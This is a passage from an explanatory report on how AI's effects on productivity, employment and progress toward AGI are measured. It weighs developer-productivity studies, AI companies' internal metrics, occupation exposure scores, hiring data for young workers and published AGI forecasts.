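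Newer and less skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. This suggests that the assistant's advice was better than a beginner's judgment but no better than an expert's. Its makers had trained it on the company's own conversations to favour the habits of the best agents, so it may have passed on their knowledge. A firm that wanted to replace its agents entirely would learn little from this, since a person chose what to send in every conversation.

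### A company that set out to double its output

Trials last weeks or months, but learning to use a tool well can take longer. A firm's records can cover years. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within 12 months by using AI. The company would measure this by counting pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check before merging them into the shared code.

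*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed one company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after she started using AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 32 after she starts, a 60% rise, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, a 10% rise. The estimated effect of AI is then to multiply her output by 1.6 divided by 1.1, or about 1.45. Their main estimate for the actual company is 1.46.

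Even this number is uncertain. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much, and He and colleagues can't rule out that the most eager developers also changed how they worked at the same time. Their basic method gave an average rise of 42% from adopting AI over the whole period. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who haven't adopted yet gave 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two estimates understate an effect that grows with use.

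Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, but it was about 50% higher after three months and had doubled after nine. Developers may have been learning to use the tools, but the tools were also improving, since Anthropic released three stronger models during the study. The study couldn't separate the two effects. If most of the gain comes with practice, short trials will miss it.

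AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022. In older projects the gain was only 12%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in large, mature projects.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests developers weren't gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 a month per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 for every pull request.

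The gain also created more work for the people who review code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that the company had to undo didn't rise, which is reassuring about obvious faults but less so about whether people will still understand the code in two years.

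Something similar is happening in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?*, a 2026 study, reports that the projects it examined closed most AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review.

### Where the gain goes between writing code and releasing it

A merged pull request still has to be released before customers can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because too many apparent non-users at the time of the study might have been using AI privately.

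The table gives their estimates of a developer's output after she has adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside her, and agents that work by themselves until a task is done.

| What they counted | Output compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
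| Separate projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The doubling at He and colleagues' company is consistent with the 30% rise in releases, because pull requests come before releases. The fall from 17.3 to 2.8 happens while code is still being written, and some of it may only reflect wordy code, since AI tools can write a lot of code for a small change. The fall after the pull request matters more to users. At that stage, people have to review the changes, decide whether they belong in the product, and prepare a version that is fit to release. Demirer and colleagues argue that AI has sped up these steps much less than it has sped up writing code.

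They express this as an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. In the standard formula, output at each stage is

Y = (a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where X is the work arriving from the stage before, H the human effort at this stage, a the weight on X, and ρ equals 1 − 1/0.25, or −3. To see what this implies, set a to one half (an invented value) and keep human effort at 1.

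| Work arriving from the stage before | Output of this stage |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 |

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and after that hardly anything except more human effort raises it further. The paralegal's firm would reach the same limit if a system drafted ten times as many witness statements but one lawyer still had to approve each one.

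Part of the drop may come from how Demirer and colleagues counted. A team that makes twice as many improvements but still publishes a new version every month makes 12 releases a year, so its users get more while the count stays the same. They also found that more new apps have appeared in four large app marketplaces since the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies write for internal use, which accounts for a lot of office programming.

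### What AI companies count

AI companies publish much larger numbers about their own staff, but they measure different things. Most of the numbers in this table come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Claim | What the company counted |
| --- | --- |
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Lines added to the main codebase that the company's records attribute to Claude |
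| Engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024 | Lines of code for the typical engineer, April to June 2026 |
| Researchers produce about four times as much with AI | The median guess of 130 employees in March 2026 |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Ratings of the company's internal work records in August 2026 |
| AI generates more than a quarter of Google's new code | Code that AI wrote and engineers then reviewed and accepted, according to its chief executive in October 2024 |

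The share of lines that Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work. A programmer might spend a morning finding out why a payment fails and then have Claude write the 20 lines that fix it. All the code would count as Claude's, though the diagnosis took most of the time. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and it also expects the true gain to be somewhat below the fourfold gain that its staff estimated. Its 80% figure could understate Claude's share of the lines, because the records miss some of Claude's code and the remainder includes lines that other software generated automatically.

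The 26% figure comes closest to measuring autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works alone). At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it can do most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. In February the company rated less than 1% of the work at level 4. By August more than 90% was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

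The index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the 26% figure the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. Even if the work Claude leads had taken up 26% of everybody's hours, and supervising Claude took no time, handing it over would make the staff only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speedup would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

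Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports a figure based on Anthropic's rating of its own work. According to the article, the company acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this share and that it's risky to have AI systems evaluate work that AI produced.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's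 July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. These reviews are much better than no outside check, but readers still can't weigh most of the evidence for themselves.

Anthropic's records include work that an experiment would miss if it only compared how long people take on tasks they already planned to do. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody would have spent four years on the fixes, which were evidently not worth that much salary, so a company that counted them as four years saved would be exaggerating the benefit.

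### How many firms use AI and what they gain

Software developers use AI much more than other office workers. He et al. cite surveys in which over 70% of developers said they used it daily in 2026. Estimates for the whole economy depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau later asked about use in any business function, and by the end of 2025 about 18% said yes.

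Most of that last jump came from rewording the question. A furniture maker whose bookkeeper used a chatbot to write emails could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one without using AI any differently. The survey also counts a firm of five people the same as a firm of 50,000, and doesn't measure how much either uses AI.

Big companies report using AI more but making only modest profits from it. In mid-2025, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed nearly 2,000 people at companies around the world. Of these, 88% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% attributed any of its operating profit to AI, and most of those put the share below 5%.

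These are executives' estimates, and few companies have a way to check them. A firm's profit, like an AI developer's revenue, is a poor measure of what AI can do, because competition can force the firm to pass its savings on to clients.

### What assisted work can't show about AI working alone

All the experiments above compare people who have AI with people who don't. None had a third group in which the AI worked alone, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what the system could do by itself.

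Suppose the paralegal has ten files to process, and each takes her an hour. System A handles three of them perfectly and is no use on the other seven, and she can tell at a glance which are which. System B handles all ten perfectly, but she doesn't know that, so she spends 42 minutes checking each one.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her time without AI | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Her time with AI | 7 hours | 7 hours |
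| Saving | 30% | 30% |
| Files that the system could finish without her | 3 | 10 |

Both systems would get the same score in an experiment. A firm that wanted to know whether it still needed the worker would have to compare the systems' unassisted work with hers. The slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured has the same limitation, because a developer can lose time by using a system badly, by checking its work too much, or because the system is worse than she is.

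Speedups are therefore evidence about the middle steps of Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale, where a person consults or works with a system, but hardly any evidence about the top ones. They don't establish a system's performance level either. A tool that helps beginners but not experts probably has a skill level somewhere between theirs, as the customer support study suggests, but only for the part of the job it helped with.

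Records from firms come a little closer to measuring unsupervised work, because people there sometimes stop checking what AI does. Late in He and colleagues' study, the company began letting AI approve some pull requests automatically. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autonomous agents raised commits from 2.4 times the usual number to 2.8 times, though people still had to review the agents' pull requests before merging them. Anthropic reports that people there stepped in 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. They may have stepped in less because Claude needed less help or because they trusted it more.

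A company could cheaply distinguish between those explanations. Experienced engineers could review a random sample of the changes that went through without a human reviewer, as strictly as they would a new colleague's work, and count the faults they would have stopped. If they did the same for changes that people wrote, the company would also learn the human error rate, which almost none of the tests of AI systems working alone provide.

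## Exposed occupations and employment data

Economists study whole occupations because one firm's records can't show whether other firms are hiring the people it no longer needs. They first estimate each occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. They then check whether employment has changed more in exposed occupations than in others.

### Scoring tasks

Much of this research builds on a method from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 separately judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. A task is directly exposed if ChatGPT alone could do this, and exposed with tools if someone would first have to build software around the model.

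Three scores combine the ratings. Alpha counts only directly exposed tasks, beta also counts tasks that need extra tools at half weight, and zeta counts both kinds in full.

Of the paralegal's seven tasks, marking emails might be directly exposed by the standards of 2023. Drafting a statement from a recorded call needs speech recognition, and checking citations needs a legal database, so both are exposed with tools. The other four are not exposed. Her alpha is therefore 1/7 (14%), her beta is 2/7 (29%), and her zeta is 3/7 (43%). These are close to the human raters' averages across all occupations, which were 14%, 30% and 46%.

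The share of American workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the score. Based on the human ratings, 3% have more than half of their tasks exposed under alpha, while up to 49% have at least half exposed under zeta. The best-known estimate, 19%, uses beta.

A high score doesn't mean that AI will replace the worker, because Eloundou and colleagues deliberately didn't separate tasks that AI would take over from tasks it would help people do. The raters knew language models well but mostly didn't do the jobs they were rating, and barbers received a fairly high score. The ratings also assume that a job is the sum of its listed tasks, but a list probably wouldn't include the paralegal's habit of noticing when an email contradicts a witness. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if this assumption is wrong, their analysis is largely invalid.

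### Remote jobs and observed use

A second approach is to count the jobs that people can do from home. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used O*NET's surveys of working conditions to rule out occupations that require, for example, working outdoors or operating vehicles. They estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. This is the closest estimate of the number of jobs covered by Legg's laptop rule. But the method classifies whole occupations, so it probably counts a paralegal's job as one that can be done from home even if she spends three hours a day away from her desk.

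The newest measures track what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. It also records whether the user handed Claude the task ("automative" use) or worked on it with Claude ("augmentative" use).

The three approaches give quite different pictures of office work. The last column comes from Anthropic's first release, in February 2025.

| Kind of work | Task ratings | Jobs that people can do from home | Share of Claude conversations (share of US workers) |
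| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerical | Up to 100% for legal secretaries, with tools | 65% | 8% (12%) |
| Legal | Mixed: writing raises a job's score and critical thinking lowers it | 97% | 1% (1%) |
| Finance, including financial analysts | Up to 100% for accountants and quantitative analysts, with tools | 88% | 6% (7%) |
| Programming and data analysis | Software developers are near the top | 100% | 37% (3%) |

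Programming is high on every measure. Clerical work scores high on the task ratings, but clerks used AI relatively little in early 2025. This might be because they had less access to AI, or because the software that would make it useful to them didn't exist yet. The index also covers only one company's customers and counts conversations, so a programmer's two-minute question counts as much as an accountant's afternoon of work.

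### How much faster a job can go

If AI instantly does the tasks that took up a share s of a worker's time, the rest of the job still takes 1 − s of the original time, so her output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level. For example, if a report takes ten hours and AI does eight hours of the work instantly, she can finish a report every two hours, five times as many as before.

Exposure scores imply much smaller gains than full automation would, because a task counts as exposed if AI only halves the time it takes. If exposed tasks take up a share s of working time and AI halves that time, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − s/2).

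| Share of the job affected | If AI makes that share instant | If AI halves the time it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.33 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 1.67 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 1.90 times |
| 100% | No limit | 2 times |

A worker whose tasks all just meet the exposure rule could at most double her output. Even the higher figures don't count the time she spends checking the AI's work, and they hold only if she can fill her day with the tasks it can't do. The paralegal can't visit five times as many witnesses unless the firm has five times as many cases.

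### When 20 engineers do the work of 100

Legg's example of a company that needs 20 engineers where it once needed 100 implies the same fivefold gain. The news site NE Herald reported it as a prediction of lower overall employment, but in the Google DeepMind interview Legg talked only about how many engineers a company would need and said he expected some disruption in parts of the labour market. The host, Hannah Fry, brought up the 80 who would no longer be needed.

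If 20 engineers can do the work of 100, whether the other 80 lose their jobs depends on how much more software people want once it is cheaper. If demand doesn't change, companies need only 20 engineers. If it triples, they need 60. The number of jobs falls only if demand grows less than fivefold.

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose wages are the only cost of producing software, the wage cost per unit falls to a fifth, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price then also falls to a fifth, and with a constant elasticity of e, demand is multiplied by 5^e.

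| Elasticity | Growth in demand | Engineers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45 |
| 1 | 5 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 224 |

The same AI system could therefore either cut the number of engineers by four-fifths or more than double it. Demand for legal help with garden fences is probably less elastic than demand for software, although some people who can't afford a lawyer now would hire one at a fifth of the price.

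### If AI becomes a commodity

These calculations leave out the cost of the AI itself. Genewein and colleagues expect that cost to become very small for work that today's systems can already do. They estimate that each year, better hardware makes a fixed amount of AI work about 1.5 times cheaper and more efficient algorithms make it about three times cheaper. The combined figure is 4.5 times, which they round down to at least four.

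If the cost falls fourfold every year, it falls by a factor of 4^10, or a little over a million, in ten years. A workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten.

They call the result "cognitive industrialization". Once many suppliers can do the same mental work cheaply, it becomes a standardised commodity, as cloth did when factories began making it, and companies can automate on a large scale. This wouldn't require AI more capable than today's. Almost anyone could afford a job like the Bun port, which took AI agents 11 days.

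Genewein and colleagues caution that people may still have to do many mental tasks, which would become bottlenecks. More advanced systems may need much more computing power, and a large share of useful work may require them. This is especially likely where people compete. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI helps attackers as well. Developers may also spend the extra computing power on research instead of serving customers. The effect on jobs depends on further assumptions that they don't make. They still think some degree of cognitive industrialization is highly plausible even if the trends last only five more years, which would cut the cost of the $1 billion workload to about $1 million.

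Cheaper computing lowers the cost of running a system but not the cost of checking its work. Suppose a system marks a batch of emails for $20, and a paralegal spends an hour checking them, which costs the firm $30. If the system's cost falls fourfold every year, it will be half a cent after six years, but the total will only have fallen from $50 to about $30. The total can't fall further until the firm trusts the system enough to check less.

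### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched employment figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, updated August 2026). The study uses monthly records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by beta score and follows employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

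Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 original jobs). This gap was 15% in July 2025.

The 19% gap among young workers mainly reflects reduced hiring rather than more dismissals, so it isn't the share of young people who lost their jobs to AI. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The declines are concentrated in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand tasks over to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge learned from textbooks than knowledge gained through years of practice.

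They describe these as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect, partly because differences in education may explain some of the gap. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed groups, the gap among young workers is about 18 percentage points. It falls to 9 after they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates have. But some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

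*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cautions against reading an earlier version of the result as a forecast for banking or accounting, and notes that firms could also keep their junior teams and have them do more work.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Jobs that involve a lot of computer work are exposed to AI, and many people began doing them from home during the pandemic. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings on AI exposure and on remote work. They argue that remote work alone could put firms off hiring beginners, who are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home.

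One study examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Analyzed separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires who were juniors. When both were included in the same analysis, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

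Carpenters rarely work from home, while financial analysts often can. By 2025, about one in 20 new hires for analyst jobs had shifted from junior to senior workers, relative to carpentry.

The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, but he found no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026). David Deming of Harvard told OPB (2026) that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started the fall.

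But remote work doesn't explain everything. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for it with Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap among young workers only fell from 18 points to 15. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the losses are concentrated where people hand tasks to AI, or why the gap kept widening in 2026. Lambert and Schindler study only the balance between junior and senior hiring through 2025, so they don't rule out a large effect of AI on jobs in general. Remote work and AI may well both contribute, but because they affect mostly the same occupations, it is hard to say how much each does.

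### Recent graduates

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, published in September 2026, Fairlie and Wu looked for a sudden change in unemployment among recent graduates. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026 because this might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to affect graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still showed no significant rise. They found some evidence of a link between unemployment in 2026 and how suitable an occupation is for remote work.

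Graduates are still struggling to find suitable work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures that put their unemployment rate at 5.6% and their underemployment rate at 42% in the second quarter of 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI isn't the main cause. The rise in both groups is reasonable evidence of a wider problem, though AI could still be adding to it for graduates.

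A test for a sudden spike could easily miss a slow decline. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) compares occupations since late 2022 and finds that unemployment has risen more in the exposed ones, especially among the young. People in those occupations aren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. That fits the drop in hiring in ADP's records.

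### Figures from autumn 2026

In Germany, the ifo Institute reported in November that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 14% since mid-2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations grew 1.8%, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). Across the EU, the institute found that the slowdown in hiring young people was concentrated in administrative and computer support. It found none in law, where AI mostly complements people's work.

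Eurofound, an EU agency, had reached a different conclusion in September. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Eurofound grouped occupations by how much workers use AI and looked at people aged 15 to 29. The rate at which they started new jobs fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, a proportional drop of 11%. The rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a drop of 13%. The 15 to 29 age range may be wide enough to hide a problem specific to people in their early twenties.

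In France, the drop in advertised jobs affects experienced workers as well as beginners. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs. In the third quarter of 2026, jobs with ten percentage points more exposure had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies than others in the same sector. Vacancies were 20% to 35% below their expected level in accounting, IT, law and several other fields. The shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring over four years' experience as for jobs requiring less than one.

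This doesn't necessarily contradict the American payroll data. An experienced accountant who keeps her job still counts as employed, even if employers advertise fewer accounting jobs. Neither Coface nor the ifo Institute claims to have shown that AI caused the declines.

Layoff counts are less useful. Goldman Sachs tracked 208,000 announced layoffs that employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Changes in what AI can do don't explain these swings. Employers choose which reason to give for layoffs, and the counts leave out jobs that firms never fill.

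### What employment data could confirm

None of these figures can confirm that a system has reached a particular level of AGI. If 20 engineers with AI do the work of 100 and demand grows fivefold, employment data will show no change, even though AI has transformed the job. A much weaker system could halve junior hiring if it did half of juniors' work and demand stayed the same.

Employment data could come closest to supporting the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because that definition is about economically valuable work. The 2026 data don't show firms in most occupations cutting most of their human hours, at every level of experience, while their output keeps growing. That pattern would be hard to explain without AI that outperformed people at much of the work.

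Morris and colleagues tied serious job displacement to Expert AGI. The absence of such displacement so far is consistent with no system having reached that level, but slow adoption could also explain it.

The fall in junior hiring doesn't show that AI has reached Legg's minimal AGI, even though a new graduate is roughly an ordinary educated adult who can learn. Firms hire graduates partly for the senior work they can grow into, and a firm that stops hiring them because a system can do first-year work doesn't know whether the system could grow into a senior role. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, warns that if firms stop hiring young people, Europe could end up with both unemployment and a shortage of skilled workers. The paralegal's firm would face that shortage in a few years, when it needed someone to run a property dispute and had trained nobody to do it.

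## Forecasts of when each threshold is reached

Published forecasts of when AI will reach human level run from 2028 to 2098. The range is wide largely because forecasters use similar names for very different thresholds.

### The thresholds and their dates

The table gives the most recently published dates by which forecasters see a 50% chance of each threshold being reached. Thresholds are ordered roughly from lowest to highest on Google DeepMind's percentile levels.

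| Threshold | Rough level | Who answered, and when | 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated coder | High, but in one occupation | Two AI Futures forecasters, April 2026 | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Competent on a few tests | About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Minimal AGI | What people can typically do | Shane Legg, December 2025 | 2028 |
| "First general" AI | Competent or Expert on a few tests, plus robotics | About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
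| AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's sense | Expert in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts and superforecasters, April to May 2026 | 2050 and 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Full AGI | Perhaps Exceptional | Legg, December 2025 | About 2031 to 2034, with no probability attached |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, including physical ones | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
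| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | The same survey | 2098 |

AI Futures is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that the leading AI company would need so much that it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median for reaching this threshold from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August.

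A company could reach this milestone before software engineering is fully automated, although AI Productivity describes the milestone as full automation. Suppose the company's engineers would produce 20 units of software without AI, the AI would produce 50 without them, and together they produce 100. The AI is an automated coder because the company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but firing the engineers would still halve the company's output.

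Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play, and reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers. In August 2025 the median forecast was April 2027. By July 2026 it was August 2028, although AI systems had improved quickly in between. The forecast may have moved later because a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT papers, so the answer depends on whether anyone builds and tests a system under the question's conditions.

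The same question once had the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so old forecasts quoted under that title are for a much lower threshold than most people mean by AGI.

Manifold's forecasting question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copied from Metaculus, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and can send it text, images and audio. The system must also answer expert-level exam questions, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. A system that could do all of a law firm's computer work would therefore still not qualify if it couldn't assemble the car.

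### The 90th percentile in every occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

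This definition is close to Google DeepMind's Expert AGI, but it adds a price limit and a stricter breadth requirement. The institute also uses professionals' 2025 performance as its benchmark, much as Genewein and colleagues limited their experts to 2010 technology. A footnote in the same article gives a different definition, which requires top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

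The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If it does, the median dates are 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), and linear interpolation between the last two dates gives about 2057 for that. This is approximate, because the medians come from different people's answers.

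The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035, followed by ten years of disagreement over whether it has arrived, could answer 2045. The institute revised an earlier report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed out that it had confused forecasts of what panellists would say with forecasts of what would happen.

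### Whether the dates rise with the bar

Forecasts put the higher level of AGI later when the same people answer about both levels. Legg puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, The Decoder reports, and Metaculus's dates for its two systems are about four years apart. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed.

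Two older surveys show the same pattern. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date between 2040 and 2050 for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, used the same name for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and reported a median of 2061.

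The pattern does not hold in other comparisons between groups. Legg's full AGI is arguably a higher bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, but his dates are 13 to 19 years earlier. The AI researchers' date of 2042 is eight years earlier than that of the institute's panel experts, even though it also covers physical work and the researchers answered 16 months before the panel did. Differences in what the respondents expect from AI must explain some of this.

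Metaculus's dates can also conflict. In early 2025, its median for weakly general AI was October 2027, and its median gap from there to superintelligence was 42 months. Adding them puts superintelligence in April 2031, over a year before its date for the first general system, July 2032. Medians from different questions don't add exactly, and different users may have answered each question. The requirement to assemble a model car may also have pushed back the date for the general system, since a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have good robots.

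### Every task or every occupation

The largest gap in the table is between two forecasts from the same survey. AI Impacts asked some of the researchers it surveyed about high-level machine intelligence and others about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

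| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2024 dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio about results that AI Impacts published only in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents, about 10% of those invited, had published at six leading venues in 2023. The sample probably underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The answers also predate GPT-5.

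An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The forecast dates for these two thresholds should therefore be about the same. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are so far apart, but there are several plausible reasons.

The questions also differed in other ways. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that people in the occupations group first had to estimate when machines could do particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may be less ready to believe that machines will soon do everything. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so researchers in the occupations group could allow for a war or a ban on AI.

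"Every occupation" may also lead people to think about the hardest cases. A researcher who gives each of ten occupations an independent 90% chance of being automatable by 2060 would give all ten a 35% chance (0.9^10). Another researcher with the same views might picture an ordinary task when asked about "every task" and answer 90%. The word "occupation" may also suggest responsibility for the whole job, which "task" doesn't.

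*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives a different explanation, that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. This contradicts the survey's wording, because AI Impacts told both groups to "Think feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have ignored the instruction.

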